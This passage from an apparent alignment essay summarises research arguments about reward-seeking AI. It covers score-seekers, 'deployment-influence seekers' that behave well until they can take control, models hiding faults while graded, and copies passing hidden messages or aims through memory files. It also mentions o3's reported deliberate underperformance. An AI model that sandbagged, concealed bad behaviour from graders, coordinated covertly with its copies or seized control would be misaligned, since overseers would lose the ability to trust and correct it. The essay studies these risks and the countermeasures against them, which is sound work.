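The four targets differ in how easily developers could satisfy them and how likely they are to reveal themselves. These are rough judgements:

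| Target | Could developers satisfy it cheaply? | How easy is it to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Yes, by recording a high number | Easiest, because the model may openly seize a high score |
| The grader's verdict | Yes, if any lenient grader will do; not if it must be one particular grader | Fairly easy, if developers know quirks that training never rewarded |
| The rater's approval | Only partly, because nobody can promise to think well of bad work | Harder, because the model hides whatever would displease people |
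| Informed approval | No, but good work earns it | Hard to tell from honesty, though the model has little reason to hide it |

A score-seeker is easy to notice because it can act only in the current episode and doesn't care what happens afterwards. It may take the reward in an honest test, or crudely try to rescue a failing task.

Mallen worries about what developers do once they notice a model's bad motives. They can release the model anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Besides teaching the model to distrust honest offers, training against the signs might produce what Mallen calls a deployment-influence seeker, which wants above all to be the model that does the work after release and so would pass an honest test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes such a model, which wants influence after release as an end in itself,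 from a schemer, which wants it as a means to long-term power.

An influence-seeker might behave well for a long time, since developers would withdraw it if they saw anything alarming. Mallen thinks there is a high risk that it would take control once it was confident it would succeed, because nobody can withdraw a model that has total power. A less demanding influence-seeker might reveal itself in exchange for a minor job, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs.

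A made-up example shows how selection could have this effect. Suppose 60% of the models a developer might produce are score-seekers, 10% are influence-seekers and 30% mean well. Each honest test catches a score-seeker 60% of the time and never catches the others. Among models that pass five independent tests, about 1.5% are score-seekers, 25% are influence-seekers and 74% mean well. The developer is now much more likely to have a well-meaning model, but also more likely to have an influence-seeker, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

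Training against reward-seeking could have a worse effect than choosing among finished models, because training changes the model. Turning a score-seeker into an influence-seeker may take a smaller change than making it care about people. The released o3 deliberately underperformed, which resembles influence-seeking, though its motive is unclear. Nobody has yet shown that training against reward-seeking produces an influence-seeker.

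### Whether the aim survives reflection

Mallen also doubts that a model would keep wanting reward if it thought about it for long, though this part of his argument is even more speculative. "Reward" means little in situations far from training. A model with full control over its own reward would have to decide what counted as a high one, and the concept wouldn't help it decide what to do with the stars. If it found strong evidence that no reward existed, it might start asking what it really wanted, and the answer could be hard to predict.

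He expects long-term aims to have an advantage in this process because almost any ambitious one gives a model reason to influence its own later aims or those of its copies. Aiming for a high score now gives it little reason to do so.

Even a small long-term aim could matter when the score isn't affected. Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to the score and 1% to gaining power in the long run. It would still take the high score in an honest test, because the immediate reward is so large. But if it could leave a hidden message for later copies without affecting its score, the 1% would determine whether it did.

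An ambitious aim might also spread after appearing in only one copy of the model. If such an aim arose once in a million tasks, it would almost certainly arise at least once in ten million. The copy that developed it could try to pass it on through memory files, shared code or messages. Redwood Research's example of a strange trait spreading is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself Mecha-Hitler on the social network X. Developers could limit private communication between copies and keep testing the model's motives after release. Continuing to train the model during use would also leave less room for a new aim and give "reward" a clear meaning, but it might teach the model to hide bad behaviour better.

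I think the argument that long-term aims would win out over other motives is weaker than the argument that reward gives little guidance. Mallen himself notes that other motives, including a moral rule against turning on its developers, can also give a model a reason to care what it becomes. People can also think about their lives for decades and still have short-term desires.

A wish for approval might outlast a wish for a score because it makes sense wherever there are people to please. Informed approval applies even more widely, because someone could have a view about a choice nobody has faced before. But the further a choice is from ordinary life, the more the model has to rely on its own guess about that view. Carlsmith's galaxy Joe is an extreme example of this.

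### When a partly well-meant model is unobserved

A small good motive can decide unobserved choices, just as a small bad one can. Suppose the overnight assistant mostly wants a high score but cares a little about the shop owner. While it expects to be graded, it hides the refund fault. Once it is convinced that it won't be scored, its care for the owner is the only motive that still affects its choice, so it repairs the program.

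Mallen thinks a non-conditioning model with some good motives could therefore do better safety research, or monitor other models more honestly, when it believes nobody will modify it. The benefit would be greatest in work that people find hard to check, where a model working for a grade has reason to make its results look better than they are. If it stopped thinking about the grade, it could try to get them right.

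A conditioning model would never show this improvement, because it would always act as if a grade were possible. The PRISM-4 experiment gives some reason to think that guaranteeing the model's score might help, but cheating fell in that experiment after a promise in the prompt, not because the model believed it was unobserved. Developers would also find it hard to confirm that a model behaved better in private, since a model that suspected they were checking might go back to working for the grade. The model's remaining motives might not be kind either, so an assistant with no score to earn and no strong feelings about refunds might leave the program as it is.
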